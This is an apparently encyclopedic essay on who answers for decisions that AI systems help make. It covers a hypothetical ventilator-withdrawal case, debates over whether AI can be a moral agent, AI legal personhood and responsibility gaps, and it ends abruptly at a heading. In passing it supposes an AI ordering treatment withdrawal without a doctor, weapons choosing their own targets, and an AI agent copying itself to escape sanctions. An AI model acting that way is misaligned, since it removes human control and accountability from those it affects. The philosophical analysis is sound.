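# Moral responsibility and machine decisions in professional judgement

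## What it means to make a decision and to answer for it

Doctors, judges, lawyers and other professionals make decisions that can end a life or take away a person's freedom. Much of this work calls for professional judgement, meaning a trained person's decision in a case that rules and evidence do not fully settle. Artificial intelligence (AI) systems now take part in this work, and some estimate a hospital patient's chance of survival. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* (2012), computer systems in a number of countries largely handle speeding fines and decisions on student loans and social benefits. The debate, which draws on ethics, law and medicine, concerns who should answer for a decision that a machine helped to make or made alone, and whether people should keep some decisions for themselves however good the machines become.

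In *The Future of the Professions* (2018), Daniel Susskind, an economist, and Richard Susskind, who has worked on AI and law since the 1980s, ask whether there are tasks that machines "ought not to perform, even if they can". They note that American courts already use software to help judges with parole decisions, and ask whether we would be comfortable with similar software passing a life sentence. Some systems rival leading physicians at diagnosis, and they ask whether we would let one decide to turn off a life-support machine. They do not answer the general question, and call for more public debate.

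The Susskinds, who expect machines to take over more professional tasks, also raise a second moral question, about who should own and control professional expertise once it sits in software. Until now the professions have controlled access to what they know. The Susskinds hope that technology will open this knowledge to people who cannot afford a good lawyer or doctor, but they worry that large technology companies will end up controlling access instead. The two questions are connected, since whoever controls a life-support system's software also has a say in when it recommends ending treatment.

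### A patient on a ventilator

In a hypothetical case, a man has been unconscious and on a ventilator in intensive care since his heart stopped several days ago. Someone has to decide whether to keep him on the ventilator or withdraw it and let him die. The hospital has an AI system that assesses such cases from records, scans and blood tests, and the hospital could use it in three ways. In the advising version, the system gives an estimate, such as a 5% chance that the man will regain consciousness, and a doctor decides what to do. In the approval version, the system proposes withdrawal, which goes ahead only if the doctor accepts the proposal. In the autonomous version, the system orders the withdrawal itself and the doctor on duty learns of it afterwards.

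The patient is fictional, but the version in which the machine advises is close to current practice. Intensive-care units have scores for estimating the risk of death, and machine learning can make these more sensitive and reliable, according to the review *Artificial Intelligence in Intensive Care* (2026). *Behaviour artificial intelligence technology to support the decision-making process* (Thoral, de Metz and colleagues, 2026) is about software for this same choice between continuing and withdrawing life-sustaining therapy.

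Doctors call treatment futile when it is unlikely to work or, as *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* (2026) puts it, not worth pursuing. Estimating a patient's chance of waking up is a prediction, but deciding whether a 5% chance justifies several more weeks on a ventilator is a value judgement. People have long disagreed about what futility means, how to establish it and what to do when the family objects. Some hospitals give the judgement to a special committee and treat its verdict as final. Critics reply that this only moves the decision from one set of doctors to another.

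### Deciding, and having the power to decide

Whether a machine makes a decision only in the autonomous version depends partly on what counts as making a decision. In *Are There Decisions Computers Should Never Make?*, the philosopher James Moor (1979) distinguished a narrow sense from a broad one. In the narrow sense, making a decision is just selecting a course of action, as when someone picks a card during a card trick. In the broad sense, it also includes investigating the options, weighing them and choosing on that basis.

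Moor argued that computers can make decisions in more than the narrow sense in which a coin toss decides something. His example was A. L. Samuel's checkers program, which looked a few moves ahead, scored the resulting positions with a formula, and adjusted the formula's weights as it played more games. It eventually beat a champion. Moor also saw no reason to require consciousness for decision-making, since people make complicated driving decisions in heavy traffic while thinking about something else.

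On these terms, the system at the bedside does a good deal of deciding even when it isn't allowed to act alone. In the approval version, it investigates, weighs and selects, and the doctor may decide only in the narrow sense, by accepting or rejecting the result. If she redoes the whole assessment, she decides in the broad sense too. In the advising version, the system does part of the investigating and leaves the weighing to her. Hospitals already divide decisions between people in a similar way. In a trial of fever control after cardiac arrest, described in the protocol *Fever management with or without a temperature control device* (2025), an outside physician assesses the prospects of patients who are still not awake and obeying commands after 72 hours, but makes no recommendation about withdrawing life support.

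Moor also distinguished the ability to make a decision from the power to make it, which requires being in the right position and having the authority. Many people may have the ability to make presidential decisions, but only one person at a time has the power. Moor used this distinction to answer the objection that people merely use computers to make decisions. He argued that a country also uses its president to make decisions, and the president is still a decision maker.

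The distinction matters a lot for the ventilator, because the hospital could run identical software in all three versions, with the same ability but different power. The hospital therefore cannot decide which version to adopt from a test of accuracy alone. A futility committee's verdict likewise counts because the hospital gave the committee authority, whether or not it judges better than the doctor on the ward.

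One can call a machine a decision maker without holding it responsible. Moor thought that computers are causally, but not legally or morally, responsible for their decisions. Porter, Ryan and colleagues (2023) use the word "decision" more cautiously in *Unravelling Responsibility for AI*, adding an asterisk after it when a machine produces the decision.

### What "responsible" can mean

The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart illustrated the ambiguity of "responsible" with a story that Deborah Johnson's encyclopedia entry *Responsibility* repeats. A sea captain was responsible for the safety of his passengers. He got drunk every night and was responsible for the loss of the ship, although he maintained that winter storms were responsible. A court found him criminally responsible, and he is morally responsible for many deaths. The word changes meaning several times in the story, and it can change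 just as easily within an argument about AI.

Porter and colleagues build on Hart's list. Causal responsibility is the most general kind and requires very little. On the test they suggest, something is a cause if it is a necessary element of a set of conditions that together suffice for the outcome. If the man on the ventilator dies, the system's output, the doctor's approval and the hospital's decision to install the software could all be causes. Role responsibility is the tasks and duties that come with a position. In their view, the system can have a task, but only people and institutions can have moral or legal duties. They add that a role has to be achievable. Nobody can take over an autonomous car instantaneously, and a hospital that gave one doctor a new proposal to check every few minutes would also be assigning an unachievable role.

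Legal responsibility, or liability, is a duty to pay compensation or accept punishment. In a common-law negligence case, the claimant must show that the defendant owed a duty of care and breached it, that the breach caused the harm, and that the harm fell within the scope of the duty. Liability can also exist without fault. Under strict liability, as Johnson explains, a company may have to pay for a defective product even if it did everything possible to make the product safe.

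People are morally responsible for something when it is fitting to praise them, blame them or demand that they justify it. This requires more than having caused it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility* describes a person who flips a switch and sets off an explosion she had no reason to expect. She caused the explosion, but we may well doubt that she deserves blame.

Answerability, one part of moral responsibility, means owing others the reasons for a decision. The man's family can ask the doctor why she withdrew the ventilator, and "the system proposed it" is at best a partial answer. Accountability is a social or institutional arrangement in which someone must explain a decision and can face consequences for it, such as a hospital inquiry with the power to discipline staff. Philosophers often use "accountability" more narrowly, to mean deserving blame. Helen Nissenbaum,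 as summarised in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, contrasts accountability with liability. The search for someone liable can end once there is a person to blame and to pay, with everyone else released, whereas accountability extends to everyone who had a part in the outcome. The hospital could compensate the family in full even if nobody could explain why the man died when he did.

### Control and knowledge

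Most philosophers hold that a person is morally responsible for an action only if she could influence the outcome (the control condition) and could have known what she was doing (the knowledge condition). Lacey (2015), in *Responsibility without consciousness*, traces a version of this pair through Hart back to Aristotle. A few philosophers treat knowledge as part of control, but separating them is useful here because a machine can affect one without affecting the other.

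The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* (2018) lists four things a person may need to be aware of to be responsible for an action: the action itself, its moral significance, its consequences and the alternatives to it. Philosophers dispute whether all four are necessary. Ignorance does not always excuse a person. If a new gym employee throws away the instruction booklet, mistakes the treadmill button for a light switch and injures someone, most philosophers would say that he can still deserve blame, because his ignorance is his own fault.

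Suppose the system is wrong and the man would have recovered. In the advising version, the doctor has control in every ordinary sense. She knows that withdrawal will kill him, and she could wait or repeat the tests. But she doesn't know that the estimate is mistaken, and whether this excuses her depends on why she doesn't know. If the hospital warned her that the system does badly with patients like this one and she ignored the warning, her position is close to the gym employee's. If she read the warning and then forgot it, philosophers disagree. Some think that only what is consciously in mind at the time counts as awareness, so she has an excuse unless the forgetting was her fault. Others reply that this would excuse a babysitter who forgets a child's allergy.

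The approval version looks the same on paper, since the doctor can always reject the proposal. But Porter and colleagues ask whether a person could *practically* have chosen otherwise, which depends on how much time she has and what happens to doctors who reject proposals. In an influential account, John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza argue that responsibility requires "guidance control" rather than the ability to do otherwise. Roughly, the process behind a person's action must be her own and respond to reasons. A doctor who examines the evidence and agrees has this control, even if a senior colleague would have overruled a refusal. A doctor who accepts every proposal out of habit seems to lack it when she accepts, though she may be to blame for acquiring the habit. The doctor knows that the man will die but may not know what led the system to its proposal, which limits the reasons she can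 give his family.

In the autonomous version, the doctor on duty meets neither condition for the withdrawal, because it happened without her and she found out too late. She may still be responsible for something earlier, for instance if she helped choose the threshold at which the system acts. If she had seen the order in time and been able to stop it, she could have been responsible for letting it go ahead. If nobody else meets the conditions, the death leaves what philosophers call a responsibility gap, where it seems someone should be responsible for a harm but nobody qualifies.

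### Three claims about machines

People who object to machines making decisions autonomously may believe that machines cannot be responsible for decisions, that they decide worse than people, or that they should not make certain decisions even if they decide better. These claims are easy to confuse, but none entails another.

Even if the system cannot be responsible for anything, it might still predict recovery better than any doctor in the hospital, just as a thermometer measures temperature more accurately than a hand on the forehead without being answerable for the reading. Its lack of responsibility also does not prove that it should not decide. A hospital might argue that its managers will answer for the system's decisions, and that patients lose nothing by this. That argument may fail, but anyone who rejects it has to show where it goes wrong.

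Suppose instead that the system decides worse. This does not affect whether it can be responsible, since a junior doctor may decide worse than a consultant and still be responsible. It also leaves open what we should say about a better system, which could arrive with the next update. It does not even always follow that the system should not decide now. Moor rejected the rule that computers should never make decisions that humans can make more competently, because some work is so dangerous or tedious that sparing people from it may be worth a loss of competence. That exception hardly seems to cover the ventilator, given the stakes.

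It is also harder than it looks to establish which of them decides worse. Moor pointed out that some decisions, such as a bet on a horse, have clear standards, so a record of successes is enough to show competence. Where the standards are fuzzy, we also have to look at the justifications. The ventilator case involves both kinds of standard. Whether a patient wakes up is clear, but if the doctor withdraws the ventilator and the patient dies, nobody finds out whether he would have woken. The standard for judging whether withdrawal was right given a 5% chance of waking is fuzzy.

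The third claim is meant to hold even if machines decide better than people, so it doesn't imply that machines decide worse, nor does it imply that they cannot be responsible. Suppose a brilliant physician from another city walks onto the ward and orders the staff to withdraw the ventilator. She may be right, and she is certainly responsible for what she does, but she has no authority to make the decision. In Moor's terms, she has the ability but lacks the power. Someone could say the same of a machine that was a full moral agent, meaning one able to act on moral reasons and open to judgement for doing so.

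An exchange from the 1970s shows how the question of whether computers can decide well gets confused with the question of whether they should decide. The computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum accepted that computers might reach correct judicial or psychiatric decisions in some cases, but held that they should not be given such tasks because they would decide on bases no human being should accept. Moor replied that a well-informed outsider can be a competent judge of other people's affairs, and that a computer might one day offer outstanding justifications. This answers doubts about competence well, but it less clearly answers Weizenbaum, whose objection did not depend on the computer getting things wrong.

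Moving from "the system cannot be responsible" to "the system should not decide" requires a further premise, for instance that only someone who can answer for ending the patient's life may decide to end it. Many people will find that premise plausible, but it is a moral claim about what we owe the patient and needs its own argument.

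## Whether an AI system can be morally responsible

Most philosophers think that if the system on the ward wrongly ordered the withdrawal of a ventilator, the system itself would not be to blame. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports broad agreement on this about current computers, though not about all possible ones. The usual argument goes like this:

1. Only a moral agent can be morally responsible.
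2. A moral agent must have certain capacities, such as forming intentions or understanding moral reasons.
3. AI systems lack at least one of these capacities.
4. So AI systems cannot be morally responsible.

The first premise follows almost directly from the definition of a moral agent, but people disagree about the other two. The third premise can be read as a claim about existing AI systems or about all possible ones. If it concerns only existing systems, the conclusion might not hold for the next model. Showing that no AI system could ever be responsible requires identifying a necessary capacity that no machine could have.

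Critics have proposed several requirements for moral responsibility. Deborah Johnson proposes intention, and Carissa Véliz proposes sentience, the capacity to feel pleasure and pain. Bernd Stahl argues that computers cannot grasp what moral statements mean, because they take no part in the way of life that gives those statements meaning. Robert Sparrow and Peter Asaro point out that computers cannot suffer, so nobody can punish them. Semler (2025), in *Moral Agency without Consciousness*, also cites Kenneth Himma, who holds that deliberation and understanding require consciousness, and Raffaele Rodogno, who holds that understanding wrongness requires moral emotions. One can accept any of these requirements without accepting the rest.

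### Intention

Johnson (2006), in *Computer systems*, argued that the behaviour of computers meets four of the five traditional conditions for moral agency, failing only the one about mental states. In her view computers have no mental states, and even if we could describe them as having mental states, they would still lack "intendings to act", which arise from an agent's freedom. She still held that computers are not morally neutral, because designers and users build their purposes into them, which makes computers part of moral life in a way that natural objects are not. For instance, an order from the ward system carries out the purposes of the system's developers and of the hospital that set its threshold. In *Computer Systems* (2011), a later version of the paper, she wrote that computers are not "alone" moral agents.

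Her argument relies heavily on freedom, but philosophers disagree about what free will is and whether people have it, so it is hard to show that a machine could never have it. List (2021), in *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, uses a less demanding definition of agency. An intentional agent represents how things are, has goals, and can act on its representations to pursue those goals. A robot could meet this definition. Daniel Dennett would call a computer responsible only if it could also reflect on its own beliefs and desires, as the fictional HAL 9000 seems to.

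List also denies that a machine's actions belong to its makers just because they made it. Parents do much to shape their children, yet an adult's actions are her own. Raul Hakli and Pekka Mäkelä think that engineering is different, because a machine whose capacities come from engineers lacks the autonomy that moral agency requires. One might compare such a machine to a person whose beliefs and desires were secretly implanted by a manipulator, and whom we would hesitate to blame for acting on them. But the developers of today's systems mostly choose training data and a training goal rather than specifying each behaviour. Their influence looks more like a parent's when they specify less of what the system does.

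In *On the Morality of Artificial Agents*, Floridi and Sanders (2004) avoid the question of mental states by defining an agent as something that responds to its surroundings, can change its state without a stimulus, and can change the rules by which it does so. Whether something qualifies depends on how we choose to describe it. Samuel's checkers program counts as adaptive if we describe only its moves, but not if we describe every line of its code, because the code that adjusts its weights stays the same. They call an agent good if all its actions respect some threshold and evil if any of them violates it. The ward system could therefore count as a moral agent that had done evil.

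An AI system still would not be morally responsible. Floridi and Sanders compare artificial agents to search-and-rescue dogs, which do good and can be trained and corrected, but are not held morally responsible. They call such agents "accountable", meaning only that they are the source of something good or evil, and suggest that people modify or delete the ones that behave badly. Véliz (2021), in *Moral zombies*, replies that to identify something as a moral agent is already to evaluate it as responsible. This is partly a dispute about words, and all three agree that the machine is not to blame. Floridi and Sanders's approach lets people say that a machine did something bad, and correct it, before anyone has worked out who is at fault. Johnson worries that this will draw attention away from the people who built and deployed the machine.

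### Feeling and moral understanding

Véliz's argument starts from the philosophical thought experiment of a zombie, an exact physical duplicate of a person that behaves just as the person does but experiences nothing. She imagines a moral zombie, which donates to charity and protects the vulnerable, or betrays and insults people, without ever feeling empathy or guilt. She argues that it could not be a moral agent. If someone tells a zombie to get off her foot because it hurts, it is unclear that the zombie moves for that reason, since it has never felt pain. Likewise, a robot may offer to carry someone's heavy shopping, but it treats the person's aching arms as part of an instruction, not as a reason. Véliz thinks algorithms are in the same position as the zombie. She admits that she cannot prove they feel nothing, but says she cannot prove this about rocks either.

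Jen Semler argues that a moral agent need not be conscious, in the sense of having subjective experiences such as pain. She accepts that it needs "access" consciousness, which only means that information is available for memory and reasoning. She asks us to imagine building a robot with every capacity that a moral agent needs, without being able to give it subjective experience. She considers four capacities and argues that the robot could have each of them.

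Semler begins with action. On the standard theory, a person acts intentionally when her beliefs, desires and intentions cause the action in the right way, and Semler argues that none of these has to involve a feeling. Kaitlyn believes that Switzerland is a country and takes her passport to Zurich, but there is nothing it feels like to believe this. Thea wants a marker so that she can write on the whiteboard, and she may feel nothing in particular about the marker. One could object that Thea wants the marker for the sake of something else, and that the chain must end in something she cares about in a way she can feel. Semler answers that the further goals may be just as abstract, and that even if fulfilling a desire feels good, the feeling need not be part of the desire. That seems right about many desires. It is less clear that a being could want anything if nothing had ever felt worthwhile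 to it, and much of the rest of Semler's argument depends on the claim that it could.

Toddlers can act, but they are not moral agents, because they lack moral concepts. Semler holds that having a concept is roughly being able to use it accurately. She expects a moral agent to use moral concepts in sophisticated ways, for instance to tell moral rules from mere conventions. Rodogno thinks this leaves out what only emotion can supply. He compares someone without moral emotions to a blind person with a device that identifies the light frequencies of whatever she touches. She can make most of sighted people's inferences about colour, but she cannot grasp why certain colours go with certain moods. Semler replies that the blind person still has the concept of red, and that she can learn that blue calms people and even how it does so.

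Pain is a harder case, but here too Semler points out that we apply the concept to other people without feeling what they feel. An agent that had never been in pain could know that people in pain want it to stop, and that causing pain is bad. She thinks this is enough for it to know its obligations. Her opponents would object that such an agent lacks understanding, because it has learned that pain is bad without grasping why.

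A moral agent must also respond to moral reasons. Semler divides this into noticing what is morally relevant, treating it as a reason, and adjusting one's decision to it. For example, Aleks can take a quick route home that would injure a bystander or a slower one that would injure nobody. He has to notice the danger and count it against the quick route, and he should choose differently if the facts were different. Véliz objects that an agent can change its decision for a reason only if it feels moved by that reason. Semler thinks this wrongly assumes that every agent must work the way people usually do. People sometimes reason their way to a decision without strong feelings, and such feelings sometimes lead them to decide badly. If we learned that feelings had played no part in someone's long run of good decisions, we would not conclude that she had failed to respond to reasons.

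Véliz can appeal to Hume, who held that beliefs alone never move anyone to act. On this view, an agent without passions could know that the bystander would be hurt and not care. Semler replies that an unfeeling agent could still want others to be well off. As with Thea and the marker, the question is whether wanting requires feeling. If it doesn't, Véliz's objection is much weaker, but if it does, Semler's robot cannot act intentionally at all.

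Semler's argument is most vulnerable on moral understanding, which requires more than following moral rules. She takes her test from the philosopher Alison Hills, her other supervisor. On this test, someone who understands why an action is wrong can follow an explanation of why it is wrong and give one in her own words. She can also draw the conclusion from the reasons and give the reasons for the conclusion, in this case and in similar ones. Semler argues that none of these abilities requires feeling. Elisa Aaltola objects that psychopaths can often tell what other people feel without sharing it, and argues that their failings show that moral agents must be able to share feelings. Semler replies that psychopaths may simply be bad moral agents, or that trouble governing their own conduct may explain their failings.

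Véliz's version of the objection is harder to answer. She allows that someone who has never given birth can sympathise with a woman in labour, but she thinks that a person needs some experience of pleasure and pain to draw on. Semler doubts that such experience helps much. She argues that Mel cannot learn from her ordinary sadness what depression is like, and that we know it is wrong to make an octopus suffer although we cannot imagine its suffering. The octopus seems a weak example, since people who object to hurting octopuses know what suffering is and suppose that the animal undergoes something comparable. Semler concedes that her examples generally involve people who are already conscious, that nothing in existence has moral understanding without consciousness, and that her claim is partly speculative. She thinks that her opponents must now explain why a little felt experience would make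 the difference. That is fair, but their failure to explain it would not show that an unfeeling moral agent is possible.

### The comparison with corporations

People already hold some things without feelings responsible, such as companies. In 1987 the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* sank in the English Channel, killing almost two hundred people. An inquiry found sloppiness throughout the ferry company but, as List recounts, no one was held as responsible in the legal proceedings as the disaster seemed to warrant. Many philosophers who study group agency would say that the company itself was responsible, and List thinks the same could one day be true of an AI system.

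List sets three conditions for moral responsibility. The entity must be able to judge its options as right or wrong and respond to those judgements, and it must also meet the knowledge and control conditions. Companies can meet the first condition through ethics committees and compliance departments. Outsiders can challenge a company with reasons and get reasons back, which Philip Pettit calls being "conversable". List describes organisations as artificial intelligences whose hardware is social instead of electronic. He does not argue that machines must be responsible because it would be convenient to have someone to blame. A hurricane is not responsible for the damage it does, even when that damage is enormous and people bear little responsibility for it. He wrote in 2021 that early AI systems did not come close to meeting his conditions.

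Bhargava and Velasquez (2019), in *Is Corporate Responsibility Relevant to Artificial Intelligence Responsibility?*, argue that corporations are the wrong model for AI systems because the two are too different. One obvious difference is that corporations have people in them. When bereaved people confront a ferry company, the directors who answer them know what grief is. List replies that what matters is whether the organisation as a whole can respond to reasons, and that a machine might do this by other means. That may be so, but corporations can't be evidence for it, because every corporation that responds to reasons has conscious members. The comparison with corporations is a good reply to anyone who thinks that only individual human beings can be responsible. It is a much weaker reply to Véliz, and Semler deliberately makes her own case without it.

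### Blaming something that cannot suffer

Writing about autonomous weapons, Sparrow argued that we cannot hold a machine responsible because we cannot punish it. Véliz agrees that punishing a robot would be "mere staging", because locking it in a cell would punish it only if it valued its freedom.

Responsibility probably doesn't depend on punishment in this way, since people blame the dead. A doctor who falsified records and died before her hospital found out is still blameworthy, even though nobody can now punish her or make her ashamed. But she could have felt guilt while she was alive, so the example doesn't show that we can blame something that could never feel guilt.

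Whether we can blame an AI system depends on what blame is. P. F. Strawson and David Shoemaker put emotions at the centre of responsibility. On such views, blame is fundamentally resentment of someone's ill will or indifference, and it calls for guilt in return. An agent without feelings cannot feel guilt, and Véliz would add that it has no ill will either, so resenting it would make no sense. Semler accepts that her argument will not convince people who hold such theories.

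Others think of blame mainly as a judgement that someone acted badly when they could have recognised the reasons against it, together with a demand that they justify themselves. Semler describes a zombie that has harmed someone, can explain what it did and why it was wrong, and offers to compensate the victim. She does not see why its inability to feel the victim's pain should stop us from holding it responsible. Some practices, such as praising it to make it happy, would lose their purpose, but it could still deserve the praise. An agent like this could be answerable, since it could give its reasons and recognise bad ones. The family of the man on the ventilator might still find its apology worthless, because they want someone to be sorry. Blaming an unfeeling agent would lack something that matters to people, but this does not show that the agent could not be responsible.

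A machine could also have something to lose. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2025) cites a game-theoretic argument by Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein that AI systems with property rights would have something at stake, so sanctions could deter them. This seems to require only that the system has goals that would be harder to reach if it lost money or computing power. But deterring something is different from blaming it. Scolding can keep a dog off the sofa, though few people think dogs deserve moral blame.

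### AI systems as legal persons

In 2017 a European Parliament report recommended that the European Commission explore making the most sophisticated robots "electronic persons", responsible for making good any damage they cause. List proposes that regulators permit autonomous AI in high-stakes settings only if the system is a moral agent or its legal representatives take over responsibility for what it does. A reply to him, *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence and Liability*, objects that demanding moral AI is too onerous, because it is technically difficult and there are other ways to check a system's quality.

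Leibo and colleagues at Google DeepMind propose a more flexible approach, which treats personhood as a bundle of rights and responsibilities that a society can assign separately. They are especially concerned with AI agents that have no owner to sue. An agent could earn enough to pay for its own servers, keep running for years after its owner's death, and then do harm. Maritime law has long dealt with a similar problem, since shipowners are often abroad or hidden behind shell companies. A court can arrest the ship itself and sell it if the owners do not come forward to satisfy the claim. Courts could likewise seize an AI agent's funds or revoke its registration. This would work only if the authorities could tell agents apart, because a sanctioned agent might copy itself and carry on under a new identity.

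A law like this could work well without making any machine morally responsible. When a court sells a ship to pay claimants, it does not think the ship behaved badly, and liability requires only that the claimants be paid. Moral responsibility can also exist without legal personhood, since slaves were moral agents even where the law treated them as property.

Leibo and colleagues would resist this contrast. In their view, communities confer both moral and legal personhood, and no deeper fact could make those decisions wrong, so communities should ask which responsibilities it is useful to assign. Joanna Bryson also thinks that societies decide what counts as a moral agent, but she sees no coherent reason to build machines that would compete with people for that status. Even if societies do decide who is a moral person, making an AI agent a legal person would not settle whether it is a moral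 one. A society that can assign the parts of personhood separately can give an AI agent a duty to pay without making it a fitting target of blame, and would have to decide about blame separately. Usefulness also seems a poor guide to that decision, because it might be useful to blame someone for a hurricane even though nobody is responsible for it.

### What current systems can and cannot do

In her doctoral thesis, *On Artificial Moral Agency*, Semler (2025) asked whether existing AI systems are moral agents. She looked at large language models, which learn from huge amounts of text, and reinforcement-learning systems, which learn from rewards. She concluded that AI systems could in principle be moral agents but that these were not. They had only minimal moral competence and lacked mental states, so they could not act intentionally. AI systems have become much more capable since she submitted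 the thesis in January 2025.

Semler argued that the AI systems she examined lacked mental states on both interpretivist and representationalist views. On interpretivist views, something has beliefs and goals if attributing them is a good way to make sense of its behaviour, so more capable and coherent behaviour counts directly towards a system having them. On representationalist views, a system must have the right kind of internal representations, and impressive behaviour is only indirect evidence of that. Her conclusion on interpretivist views is now the more doubtful of the two, especially for AI agents that pursue a task over a long period and remember what they have done.

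Current systems plausibly meet several of the less demanding conditions. An AI agent that keeps a memory and adjusts its behaviour can meet Floridi and Sanders's conditions, at least under some descriptions. A system that has the patient's records and can order the withdrawal of treatment has relevant information and selects between options, which is a minimal version of what List means by knowledge and control. Semler accepts that some AI systems already use moral concepts accurately, though she doubts that simple uses are enough for possessing them. A language model can also explain in fresh words why it would be wrong to keep a man on a ventilator against his wishes, and apply the same explanation to a feeding tube. These appear to be some of the abilities Hills lists.

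Nobody has shown that any current system is conscious, can suffer or feels guilt. People who think responsibility requires any of these therefore have no good reason to hold today's systems responsible.

Whether AI systems can respond to reasons is disputed. Véliz wrote in 2021 that we cannot persuade an algorithm with good reasons and can only program it. That was a fair description of the chess programs and advertising algorithms she discussed. Today, if a doctor tells a language model that the patient had refused long-term ventilation, the model may well change its recommendation. Véliz could reply that the doctor's sentence is just another input, but it would also be an input to a human colleague. She therefore has to explain how the colleague differs, and her answer is that he feels the force of the reason.

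Semler's account suggests a test that doesn't depend on feeling. If a system responds to moral reasons, its recommendation should change when the patient's wishes change but not when only the wording of his record does, even in cases unlike those it learned from. Passing would be evidence that the system responds to moral reasons, but would leave open whether it has beliefs and desires.

In the thesis, Semler also separates agents whose actions can be morally wrong from agents who are responsible for what they do. She argues that current systems are far from being either, and, on separate grounds, that people should not delegate moral decisions to them. A future system could therefore be capable of acting wrongly without being responsible for its actions. If it withdrew the ventilator from a man who would have recovered, it would have acted wrongly but would not be to blame.

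## Who is responsible when a machine's decision does harm

If the ward system is not to blame for a wrongful withdrawal, it seems natural to blame the people who made or used it, as we usually can with ordinary machines. Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, explained this practice by the role of the operating manual. The manual describes what the machine will do, so an operator who follows it has control of the machine and accepts responsibility for the results. Someone who burns down his house with a candle is responsible for the fire, but the manufacturer is responsible if the candle explodes.

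Matthias thought that this arrangement does not work for machines that keep learning, because no manual can list what they will do. One of his examples is a lift that learns the traffic patterns in an office tower and one day leaves an executive waiting for half an hour, so he misses an important meeting. The manufacturer did not choose this behaviour and could not have predicted it. The behaviour is also not a defect in the ordinary sense, because a system that learns by trial and error has to make some errors, and its designers have to allow them.

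Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, made a similar argument about weapons. He imagined an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs soldiers who have laid down their arms, and asked whom we should try for the war crime. Put together and applied to machines in general, the reasoning goes roughly like this:

1. The machine is not morally responsible for its decision.
2. Its makers could not have foreseen the decision, so they are not responsible for it.
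3. Its users could not control the decision, so they are not responsible for it either.
4. Nobody else is responsible for it.
5. Someone should answer for the harm.
6. So there is a responsibility gap.

Sparrow gives two reasons for excusing the makers. They may have warned buyers that the system sometimes picks the wrong target, in which case the buyers accepted the risk. And a system that learns from its surroundings may make choices that its programmers neither predicted nor encouraged. Like List, he compares the makers to the parents of grown children.

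Armies would prefer to hold the commanding officer responsible, as they do with artillery, where the officer who orders fire accepts that some shells will land off target. Sparrow thinks this is fair as long as the weapon is merely unreliable, but not once it really chooses its own targets. He compares such a weapon to a child soldier, who understands too little to be responsible but is independent enough that the officer does not control what the child does.

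The argument depends on the claim that someone should answer for the harm, which is easy to overlook. Sparrow defends this claim for war. He thinks we owe even our enemies enough respect that someone can be held responsible for killing them, and that grieving relatives are entitled to know who was responsible and why. The point about relatives seems to apply equally well in a hospital. Matthias says less to defend the claim. He accepts that when a technician on Earth loses a remotely controlled Mars vehicle in a sandstorm, nobody is responsible and society bears the cost, so he needs to explain why a learning machine's errors are different. His answer seems to be that we will depend on such machines more and more, and cases where nobody is responsible will therefore become common.

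Sparrow concludes that using such weapons would be unethical, while Matthias thinks we cannot do without machines that learn and that morality and law will have to adapt. Matthias mentions a system that looks for lung cancer in biopsy images, meant for rural areas without an experienced pathologist. Requiring a pathologist to check every result would defeat its purpose.

### Four kinds of gap

A responsibility gap exists when even a perfect investigation would find nobody responsible for a harm. This differs from a case where someone is responsible but can't be found. Lauwaert and Oimann, in *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies*, give the example of stepping in chewing gum, where the person who dropped it is to blame but is long gone. A gap also differs from a case with many culprits. On the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise*, a crew member had gone to sleep and left the doors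 open, and someone else had failed to check them. Several people were responsible, and the difficulty was in working out how much each of them was responsible for.

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, argue that Matthias and Sparrow describe only one of four gaps, the *culpability gap*, where something goes wrong and everyone involved has a good excuse. They also argue that gaps can arise even with software that does not learn. Suppose a program wrongly rates a defendant as dangerous and he spends months in jail awaiting trial. The programmers may have had no way to foresee the error, and the judge may have had no reason to suspect it. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci worry that people who can count on an excuse will take less care, that victims will be less likely to receive compensation, and that the public may look for a scapegoat.

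The *moral accountability gap* is close to a loss of answerability. People can no longer explain their own decisions to each other, as when a doctor relies on a diagnostic system and cannot tell her patient the reasons for the diagnosis. This can happen even when the diagnosis is correct and nobody is harmed.

The *public accountability gap* concerns what officials owe to citizens. When a public body turns its rules into software, much of the discretion moves from the officials who meet the public to programmers and data analysts, who often work for private companies. If a parole board turns down a prisoner because of a risk score, the prisoner might ask for the board's reasons and learn that the company that produces the score treats its workings as a trade secret.

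An *active responsibility gap* arises when the people who design or use a system don't see preventing harm as their job, or lack the skill or motivation to do it. A hospital manager might buy the ward system to save time and assume that safety is the developer's responsibility, while the developer assumes that the hospital will test the system on its own patients. This gap can easily lead to the other three gaps.

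Santoni de Sio and Mecacci doubt that any one technical or legal fix will close all four responsibility gaps. Software that explained its decisions clearly would help the doctor talk to her patient, but it would not make the hospital manager more careful. Philosophical replies to the gap argument are limited in the same way, since a reply may identify someone to blame, someone who owes an explanation, or only someone who must pay compensation.

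### Blaming people for deploying the system

One reply is that makers and users do have the relevant knowledge and control. They freely chose to release a machine, knowing that they could not foresee its particular decisions. We likewise blame a drunk driver for a pedestrian's death even though he did not foresee which pedestrian he would hit.

Matthias anticipated this in a footnote, where he allows that the manufacturer might be responsible for *selling* unpredictable lifts without properly advertising the dangers, but he calls this "a different point". The case of the drunk driver suggests that it is not so different, since the driver's fault lies in having set out at all and we still hold him responsible for what followed. Kiener cites Marcus Schulzke's similar view that military commanders are to blame for an autonomous weapon's killings if they failed to take adequate precautions.

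Of the four replies, only this one directly identifies someone to blame, and only if deploying the system was wrong. If the hospital tested the ward system carefully and had good reason to think it would make fewer fatal mistakes than doctors do, installing it may have been the right choice. It would then be odd to blame the hospital for one of the remaining mistakes. The reply therefore leaves the responsibility gap open for careful deployments, which are the cases Matthias found most troubling.

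### Taking responsibility

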